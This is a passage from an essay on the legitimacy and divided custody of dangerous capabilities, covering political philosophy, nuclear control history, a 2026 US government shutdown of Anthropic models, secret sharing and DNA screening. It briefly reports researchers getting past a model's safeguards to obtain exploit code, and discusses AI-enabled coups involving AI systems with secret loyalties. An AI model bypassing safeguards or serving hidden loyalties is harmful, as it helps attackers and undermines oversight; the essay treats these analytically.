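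Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, and they keep any lower tier that they qualify for. But Anthropic may reduce or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and its published rules name no outside body that would hear an appeal. Anthropic needs to be able to cut off a dangerous user within minutes, but it doesn't need to be the only one that reviews the decision a week later.

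Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing. Four years earlier, Shevlane had answered the charge that structured access would concentrate power in technology companies by pointing out that a developer can keep the model on its own computers while somebody else decides who may use it.

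## Who has the right to be the holder

Shevlane pointed out that a developer can run a model while somebody else decides who may use it. Whoever decides needs the right to do so, and being good at deciding may not be enough. Suppose a biologist works out how to make a virus deadlier, judges the danger correctly and keeps the method secret for honest reasons. Her silence may delay a vaccine, and a mistake by her could kill people in other countries. The people affected didn't choose her, and she holds the secret only because she found it first.

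### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when one person has authority over another. His normal justification thesis holds that the usual way to establish authority is to show that people would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by judging each case themselves. Those reasons include moral ones, so an authority can bind people who lose by obeying. A security firm may want Mythos to win customers, but it also has reason not to put hospitals at risk. If a good holder turns the firm down, accepting the refusal may be the best way for the firm to act on all its reasons.

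According to Raz, obeying an authority differs from taking advice because the authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons for acting. A researcher who publishes a method whenever she feels more certain than the holder treats the holder as an adviser.

A holder can pass Raz's test without being the best judge. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a dangerous method, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. If all ten instead follow one holder that makes this mistake 10% of the time, the chance falls to 10%. Each laboratory is a better judge than the holder, but they do better by obeying it because, when they decide separately, one laboratory's mistake is enough to release the method. The holder may also withhold more safe methods, which would count against it.

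Raz thought that authority varies from person to person. In his example, a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs. He later added that his account covers only matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself, which plausibly include preventing mass death. He also added that people must be able to find out whether an authority is legitimate. That is harder when the holder's reasons are secret, so a holder that nobody can check has a weak claim to authority even on Raz's account.

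### Being right and being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. But he argues that nobody may impose a decision on others unless the justification for that power is acceptable to every qualified point of view, meaning roughly every reasonable one. People can reasonably doubt any list of the wise, because those who pass a test of knowledge may share a bias that the test misses and that does more harm than their knowledge does good.

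In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meeting. A holder drawn from those experts might share their view of AI for reasons unrelated to skill, so someone could reasonably refuse to defer to it.

Raz can answer that a badly biased holder would also fail his test, since people would act worse by following it. He and Estlund disagree most clearly about a holder that really is better but cannot prove it to reasonable doubters. Such a holder may already have authority under Raz's normal justification thesis alone, but Estlund would deny it authority no matter how many disasters it would prevent.

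Estlund does not think fairness is enough either, because a coin toss is also fair. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance, in a way that people can accept without first agreeing on who is wise. He also describes a case that supports giving an accidental holder some authority. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger to follow instructions and help the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, and in Estlund's view refusing therefore doesn't cancel the attendant's authority. That authority ends once the ambulances arrive. Someone who stumbles on a deadly method may be in a similar position for a few days, which would justify Critch's advice to keep quiet and consult, but not a permanent right to decide.

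### What guardians would have to know

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had in effect handed the most important decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group of officials and experts. He called this guardianship, after the rulers in Plato's *Republic* who govern because they know best.

Guardians would need the moral competence to know which ends are right and to want to pursue them. They would also need the technical competence to know which means will work. The trusted-holder argument requires most of this under other names. Its judgement condition is a form of technical competence, and restraint is close to wanting the right ends. The argument doesn't cover how the holder would know which ends are right.

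Two holders with perfect forecasting records could agree on the probabilities and still disagree about whether to release a biological technique. Suppose that releasing it would save 100,000 lives but has a 0.001% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 80,000, so a holder that counted only people alive now would release it. One that also counted future generations, or that thought nobody may risk everyone's life, would withhold it.

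Dahl saw no reason to think that specialists in nuclear strategy had better moral judgement than other citizens. Decisions about nuclear strategy also drew on many fields outside their expertise and on guesses about a kind of war that nobody had fought. He did not object to delegation, but delegation becomes guardianship when people can no longer take the decision back. A patient who lets a surgeon choose the technique, for example, can still refuse the operation.

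*Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) proposed a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study one issue for perhaps a year with expert advice. This would suit the example above, with forecasters supplying the 0.001% figure and citizens deciding whether the gamble was acceptable.

### Decisions that nobody can debate in public

The case for guardianship is strongest when a public debate would itself reveal the hazard. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, yet almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. In 1943 the Secretary of War asked Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating wartime spending, to leave the project alone, and he agreed. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. Even without technical details, a debate in Congress would have told Germany that the United States thought a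 bomb possible, and that idea was the hazard.

A minipopulus could not reliably have kept that secret either. At the rate of spying in wartime Los Alamos, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 26% for a thousand people and about 0.4% for a panel of twelve. A few vetted citizens could therefore study a real secret, but twelve people represent the public much less well than a thousand.

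Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, offers a better reply in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He argues that citizens can debate in public what kinds of things officials may keep secret, even when they can't debate the secrets themselves. A legislature could decide who may withhold a pathogen method, for how long and under whose supervision, without naming any method. The argument for guardianship then applies only to particular decisions made under those rules, and guardians have no special claim to write the rules.

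Elected representatives can oversee some of those decisions, but only with help from security-cleared scientists and lawyers who work for them and not for the holder. In July 2003, officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret surveillance programme that he could not discuss with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that, as neither a technician nor a lawyer, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully. He kept a sealed copy of the letter so that he could later prove he had objected.

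### The first plan for an international holder

National oversight gives foreigners no say, although a nuclear war would kill them too. In early 1946 a US State Department committee led by Dean Acheson, the department's second most senior official, asked a group of consultants for a plan to control atomic energy worldwide. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company, led the consultants, who included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

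The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the US State Department published in March 1946, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control dangerous nuclear facilities and license countries to carry out only safer work. It rejected a treaty that relied on inspectors because, if countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each country secretly intended to build bombs. Under the proposal, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also do research, to attract good scientists and recognise new dangers. It would spread its plants among countries so that, if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and would still have plants on theirs.

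The report relied on warning rather than punishment. But Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, demanded swift punishment for violators in his speech on 14 June 1946. He said that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months. Arrangements for control would follow.

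The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and industry to an authority in which the United States and its allies had most of the votes, while the United States kept its bombs and a large say in when the system was ready. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own. Both governments could say they accepted international control, but each wanted the other to take the risk during the changeover. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

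At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it was never adopted. A better sequence of steps might not have saved it, since Stalin's bomb project was under way and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan that stopped it. The proposed authority had a better claim to decide for the world than either government, but rivals had to trust each other enough to set it up before it could begin work.

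### The order of June 2026

Eighty years later, the US government and a private holder disagreed about which of them had the final say. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced AI systems. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet these systems for up to a month before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders.

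Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to cut off access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

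The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. The government's side comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

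Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company later tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, the demonstration gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon had shown, not everything someone might do with the same bypass. The government has not published its assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew of something worse.

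Some of the roughly 200 organisations that had an earlier version, Mythos Preview, kept it after the shutdown. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*, Anthropic had offered the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a place in Glasswing after months of negotiation with the European Commission, but the order stopped that. Defense One (2026) relays an official's claim that even the US National Security Agency's red teams, which attack the government's own systems to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing.

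On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Bloomberg that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). ENISA waited until September, when Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that it was testing Mythos 5 but did not have the newer 5.1.

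### What each side said about the process

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for such a power days before the order, along with protection against political favouritism. The company objected more to the way the government had made its decision than to its authority to decide.

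The government thought its process was good enough. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he thought the order had not needed the review by other departments that an export licence usually gets. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order, which makes that path less voluntary than it looked. OpenAI had already said on 26 June that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved.

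Some outsiders sided with the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out an export lawyer's argument that officials have very broad authority and used it quickly, before a sensitive capability could spread. Speed is an advantage because a government that first spends months writing rules will be too late if an attacker needs only one afternoon with a dangerous model.

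Other critics accepted the power but objected to how the government used it. Brad Carson, who leads the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but must insulate such decisions from "impulse and political favoritism". He had reason for concern, because earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but that possibility is hard to rule out because the government gave no public reasons.

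R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. But when a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer is a chokepoint, and Anthropic shut Fable down within hours. Americans lost access too, so the government did not get the cut-off by nationality that it wanted. The paper's objection is much stronger for open-weight models.

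### Whether the order was lawful

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

It is unclear whether a foreigner who asks a model a question has received an export. The export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but someone who uses Fable never sees its parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using Fable to cloud computing, which the export bureau has classed as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training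 their own models on huge numbers of its answers, as Anthropic has warned. The essay argues that existing rules count against this reply, because the bureau has said that having potential access to a technology does not mean having received it. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but barred nearly all foreigners everywhere.

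No court decided whether the export controls on Anthropic's models were lawful. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Its chief executive asked what would stop officials from doing the same to another company, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion dropped the case days after the government lifted the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Officials can therefore impose such controls again without knowing, or having to show, that they are lawful.

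### Proposals for a power to block

Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed clearer rules. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill from July, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises the company's draft from October. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November.

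| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, July | Department of Homeland Security | In certain emergencies |
| Senate draft, September | Federal government | If the model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | If it poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people |
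| Gottheimer and Lawler, November | National Security Agency, through its recommendations | After a review of 30 to 60 days before release |

Anthropic's draft answers several complaints about the June order. Commerce would have to show its evidence to a judge before it could suspend a model, and no other federal agency could halt one on its own. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's demonstration would have fallen far short of the threshold. But a company that wants to release models benefits from a high threshold, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Politico that the bill reflects the company's own proposals. The word "imminent" is a particular weakness, because if a model helped someone design a virus that took a year to build, a judge might not find the danger imminent until long after a suspension could have helped.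 The draft would also let AI companies pay their evaluators directly, the kind of arrangement that produced misleading pollution audits in Gujarat.

The Gottheimer and Lawler bill requires a review even without an emergency, but it allows developers to release a model if the government misses its deadline. This is a reasonable way to protect developers from delay, though an agency with too few experts could miss the deadline and allow the release of a dangerous model.

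A US law requiring government approval before a company releases a model would probably survive in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the Constitution allows such a requirement, but that Congress would first have to pass a new law. Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because courts presume such a ban on publication unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The US government may therefore find it easier to claim a right to control hazardous capabilities than hazardous knowledge.

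Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what the new Congress will do about AI.

### Seizing power with the held system

A holder of advanced AI might use it against the people it is supposed to protect. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed soldiers, officials and police to cooperate, and many of them could refuse. If AI systems do the work of these people, the plotters need far fewer people to cooperate.

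They describe three ways this could happen. AI systems in the government or army might be openly loyal to its leaders instead of the law. The AI systems might have secret loyalties that someone trained into them. Or a few people might have exclusive access to abilities that help with a coup, such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. The third is close to the exclusive access that the trusted-holder argument requires.

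A holder with fewer insiders is less likely to leak a hazard, but it also has fewer people who might tell the public about misuse or refuse to take part in it. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 0.004%. With only ten people, it is about 90%.

One reply is that no developer is far enough ahead. If rivals are only a few months behind, they and their customers will soon have similar systems for defence. This is reassuring as long as the gaps stay small. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that the leading project could pull away once AI systems do most of the research. A holder that kept rivals out would also lengthen its lead.

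Sceptics can also point out that a company with a highly capable model still has no army. That makes a coup by a company less likely, at least until armies depend heavily on AI systems the company built. The point is less reassuring when the holder is a head of state who already commands soldiers and police. Moving a dangerous capability from a company to a government may therefore give it to a holder with a better legal claim to it but also more power to abuse it.

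Sharing the capability widely would prevent a monopoly but could arm terrorists. Davidson and his co-authors recommend a middle course of giving access to several institutions that can check one another. Suppose a legislature, a court-appointed inspector and two rival companies all had the same hacking capability as the government. If each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the four would add about four percentage points to the yearly risk of a leak. That extra risk seems worth accepting if one of them could detect or resist a coup, but not if they all answered to the same president.

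Developers could also train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. This protects against an official who can only send requests to the model. It protects much less against the holder, who can retrain the model or run a copy without the refusals, unless others can inspect what it does.

The dispute over Anthropic shows a company and a government limiting each other's power. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance, and the government showed that it could switch off the company's best model in an evening. A government that owned the model would not have faced that refusal, and a government with no power to intervene could not have stopped the company even if Fable had been as dangerous as Sacks believed.

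### What accountability would require

A legitimate holder needs a legal basis for its power. Anthropic's ownership of its models gives it the right to refuse customers, but not the right to expose everyone else to the risk of developing those models. A government's authority over that risk should come from a law that specifies what officials may block and on what grounds. National law is still incomplete, because it gives no say to the foreigners it affects. The June order cut off a European public agency that had no vote in the United States, and the European Commission has since been working with ENISA on its own plan for access to advanced models. A treaty could give foreigners a say if rival governments could agree on one.

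People also need to know the holder's reasons. Commerce could have kept the bypass secret and still published what kind of threat it feared and what Anthropic had to do to end the ban. If even that would help an attacker, the holder can give its full reasons to a judge or inspector with security clearance and publish a summary. It should also set a date for releasing the rest.

An appeal has to reach someone outside the holder quickly. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the main law people use to challenge federal agencies in court, which left a company such as Legion with narrower arguments. When an emergency leaves no time for a hearing, the holder could act first and face a review within days. For example, a model could stay off for a week while a judge read Amazon's report, and the shutdown order would lapse unless the judge renewed it.

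The hearing must also be fair. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his lawyers could not see some of the secret evidence against him. In 2022 the Energy Department annulled the decision because the process was flawed. Lawyers with security clearances could have tested that evidence without making it public.

Finally, others must be able to remove a holder that abuses its position. This is much easier for a capability than for knowledge. A court could order a company to hand control of a model to somebody else, and technical means of dividing control could stop the company from continuing to use it alone. But Oppenheimer still knew how to build bombs after he lost his clearance. Others can therefore have a say in who holds a piece of knowledge only before the holder learns it.

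## Dividing custody so that no single party must be trusted

A bank can fit two locks on a vault and give the keys to different managers, so that neither can open it alone. Access to a hazard can be divided in the same way when no single holder deserves full trust. Any custodian may be careless, biased or corrupt, as long as too few fail at once to release the hazard. If several parties each hold a complete copy, however, every one of them must be trusted. The United States and Russia each keep an official stock of smallpox virus, for example, and either could misuse its own without the other's help.

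### When anyone can go ahead

When any one of many people can act alone, the person who most underrates the harm decides for everybody, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this curse with the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have brought them there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

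In their model, N people each estimate the value of releasing something, and each releases it if the estimate is above zero. An estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance, p, of wrongly thinking the release worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is about 50% for four people and 58% for five. Nobody in the model is biased towards release, but letting any one of them act alone makes the group biased.

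Requiring all five to agree creates the opposite problem, because a single pessimist can block a release that would have done good. The table uses the same model to compare rules for five people, with a true value of −1 for the harmful release and +1 for the useful one.

| Consents needed | Harmful release goes ahead | Useful release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | 0.3% |
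| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

A person deciding alone would make each mistake, a wrong release or a wrong refusal, 16% of the time, so a majority of five makes both much less often. If harmful and useful proposals are equally common, the best rule is to require four consents when a wrong release does 100 times as much damage as a wrong refusal, and all five when it does 1,000 times as much.

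A party with a veto may also use it for its own ends. In the early years of the United Nations, the Soviet Union often used its Security Council veto to keep new members out. Baruch wanted to exclude that veto from nuclear control.

People can also avoid the curse by acting only when the case for release seems unusually strong. In a version of the model where releases are good as often as bad, each of two people should go ahead only if their estimate of the release's value is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to the idea that the curse affects anyone who can act alone. That is fair, but a discoverer who doesn't know how many others have the same idea can't work out the right threshold. Divided custody also restrains people who have never heard of the curse.

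Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. As Bostrom and colleagues suggest, people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. The objection to their advice is strongest when custodians might be hiding their own wrongdoing, and weakest for something like a pathogen, where one mistaken release can be permanent.

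The choice of voters also matters. If only people able to do a dangerous experiment can vote, those who never learned how because they thought it unwise have no say. A panel made up entirely of AI developers would have the same bias.

### Splitting a secret into shares

Suppose eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary locks, they need 462, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a mathematical way to set the same kind of threshold without physical locks.

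Take a secret that is just the number 7, which any two of three custodians should be able to recover. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random multiplier, say 3, and calculates

f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11

for x = 1, 2 and 3. "Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The results are 10, 2 and 5, and each custodian gets one of them as a share. The person who made the shares then destroys the original secret and the multiplier.

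Any two custodians can recover the secret from their shares. The first two shares differ by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the multiplier is 3 and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third shares also differ by 3, and 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. The first custodian alone knows only that the secret and the multiplier add to 10 modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a multiplier of 10, or 4 with a multiplier of 6. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one multiplier, and all are equally likely, so one share reveals nothing about the secret, however powerful the custodian's computer is.

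The method works because two points determine a straight line. If three custodians are required, the formula also needs an x² term, because it takes three points to determine that kind of curve. The secret is usually the key to an encrypted file, so the shares can stay short even if the file is large.

Shamir pointed out that custodians can replace all the shares without changing the secret. Old and new shares can't be combined, so a thief has to steal enough of them between two replacements. Suppose a thief needs three of five shares and has a 10% chance of stealing each one in a year. Over ten years, the thief would have about a 77% chance of succeeding if the shares never changed, but about 8% if the custodians replaced them every year. Replacement does not help against a corrupt custodian, who receives a new share like everyone else.

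### Three custodians out of five

Suppose that each of five custodians has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, and that any three can open the file. The probability that at least three are corrupt is

(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

compared with 10% for a single holder. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four custodians out of five.

The same calculation gives the chance that honest custodians will be locked out. If each has a 10% chance of being dead, unreachable or without their share when the others need it, too few will be available about 0.9% of the time. Requiring all five would cut the risk of corrupt use to 1 in 100,000 but raise the risk of a lockout to 41%.

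Adding custodians can make the secret less safe if the number who must consent stays the same. If any three of twenty could open the file, there would be a 32% chance that at least three were corrupt, more than three times the risk with one holder.

Custodians may also fail together. If half of each custodian's 10% risk comes from a single cause that would corrupt all five, such as a shared supplier or a government that can give them all orders, the risk of corrupt use rises from 0.9% to about 5%. Making sure that no single cause can reach three of them, for example by having at most two custodians in any country, would help more than a better lock, which would make little difference.

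Scott Sagan gave a similar warning about nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the September 2001 attacks led American officials to add guards. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains part of Sagan's argument with an aircraft. An extra engine makes it less likely that every engine will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Likewise, every extra guard is another possible accomplice for the attackers. Bunn and Sagan report that, in one database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

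Sagan also worried about shirking, where people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. In his hypothetical example, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards would then stop an attack 84% of the time, five would stop it 56% of the time, and six would never stop it.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objects that there are no public data on how strong this effect is. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the group's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and never collapses. He adds that a larger force has enough people to ensure that nobody does a critical task alone. Bunn is right that Sagan's figures can't be used to decide how many guards to hire, but they do show why it is a mistake to treat people as independent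 backups.

Shirking could be a serious problem for custodians who vote on releases. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each of the five was wrong 16% of the time. If each read the evidence less carefully because four others were reading it, and the individual error rate rose to 30%, the majority would be wrong 16% of the time, no better than one careful person. Custodians could reduce this risk by writing down their reasons before they see anyone else's.

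### The two-person rule

The US armed forces divide control among the people who handle nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed reliability checks and be able to spot a wrong action promptly. Two people whose certification is still provisional can't form a team. The people who store tamper seals must not be the ones who install them.

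In American missile silos, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Bunn reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule.

If 0.06% of staff were spies, as at Los Alamos, and managers paired people at random, about one pair in 2.8 million would consist of two spies. The real risk is higher because a spy can recruit a colleague. Criminals can also coerce two people at once, as the gang in Northern Ireland did with the two bank managers.

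Equipment can also enforce division. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes coded locks on warheads and the separate storage of critical parts until an authorised order arrives. Where NATO allies would deliver American nuclear bombs with their own aircraft, a US unit keeps the bombs until it receives a valid order to hand them over.

None of this divides the decision at the top. The two-person rule protects an American president's control from a rogue subordinate, but even a reckless president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

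### Keys for the police

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority listen in. The government would split each chip's key into two parts, giving one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to the Treasury Department, and investigators would need both. An arrangement in which somebody other than the user keeps a key is called key escrow.

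Clipper's two custodians both belonged to the executive branch, so a president who wanted to abuse the system could have pressured both. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the chip's encryption while making the escrow useless. Investigators needed a block of data that the chip sent with each call, but the check on that block was only 16 bits long. A forged block would pass after about 65,000 attempts on average, which a computer could make in about an hour. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government dropped the plan within a few years.

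In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Blaze and ten other security specialists argued more broadly that escrow on the scale the government wanted would make encryption less secure and more expensive. Police wanted fast, secret access to a huge number of keys, so many organisations and employees would have to handle the requests, and their stores of keys would attract thieves and spies.

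In 2015, when American and British officials were again asking for access to encrypted messages, the same eleven people and four others published *Keys Under Doormats*. They pointed out that many newer systems discard keys after use, so that someone who later steals a key can't read old messages. Guaranteed access for the police would undo that protection. It would also be hard to decide which governments should have access to a product used worldwide.

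These objections are weaker against dividing custody of a hazard. Escrow gives outsiders access to secrets that only the users need, whereas somebody will hold the hazard anyway. Police would have used escrow constantly, while custodians of a dangerous method might need access to it once a decade and could spend weeks checking each request. The warning about complexity still applies, because Blaze defeated Clipper's escrow without corrupting either custodian.

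### A hazard list that users never see

Sometimes custodians can use a divided secret without putting it back together. Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence against a list of dangerous ones, but a public list would guide attackers, particularly if it included little-known hazards. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit foundation, offers a screening system that hides the list from the companies and their customers, and hides the customers' orders from SecureDNA.

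The company's computer breaks an order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a number, h. It disguises h by raising it to a random power and sends the result to several key servers. Each server raises what it receives to a power based on its own share of a secret key, s. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the company's computer can multiply the replies together, remove the disguise and obtain hˢ. No server has access to h or the whole of s. The system then looks for hˢ in a database of hazards encoded in the same way. Someone who stole the database could not test guesses against it without help from enough of the key servers.

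The servers' shares work much like those in Shamir's scheme. Shamir helped design the system, as did Ronald Rivest, one of the critics of key escrow.

A customer can still find out whether a sequence is on the list by ordering it and seeing whether the company refuses, so the system has to limit repeated attempts. The people who compile the list know what is on it. Splitting the key adds little protection against a corrupt operator if one organisation runs all the servers, because that organisation can combine the shares itself.

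### What people have already learned

All these methods protect a file, a key or a machine, but nobody can divide what a person already knows. A biologist who split the description of a dangerous procedure among five custodians and destroyed her own copy could still write it out from memory. Once three custodians open the file and read it, they know the procedure too.

Shamir's example of a company signing cheques avoids this problem. Three executives put their shares into a machine, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key, so none of them learns it. Custody of a hazard is likewise safer if the custodians authorise a machine to do a task with the secret instead of reading it themselves.

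Dividing custody also does not prevent rediscovery. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep quiet. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was harmful. Requiring all four governments to consent to disclosure would not have stopped them.

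Suppose each of five custodians has a 1% chance a year of losing their share to a thief, and they replace the shares every year. The thief would collect three shares about once in 100,000 years. But at Ablon's rate of rediscovery, the secret's half-life would still be only 11.8 years.

### Dividing control of an AI model

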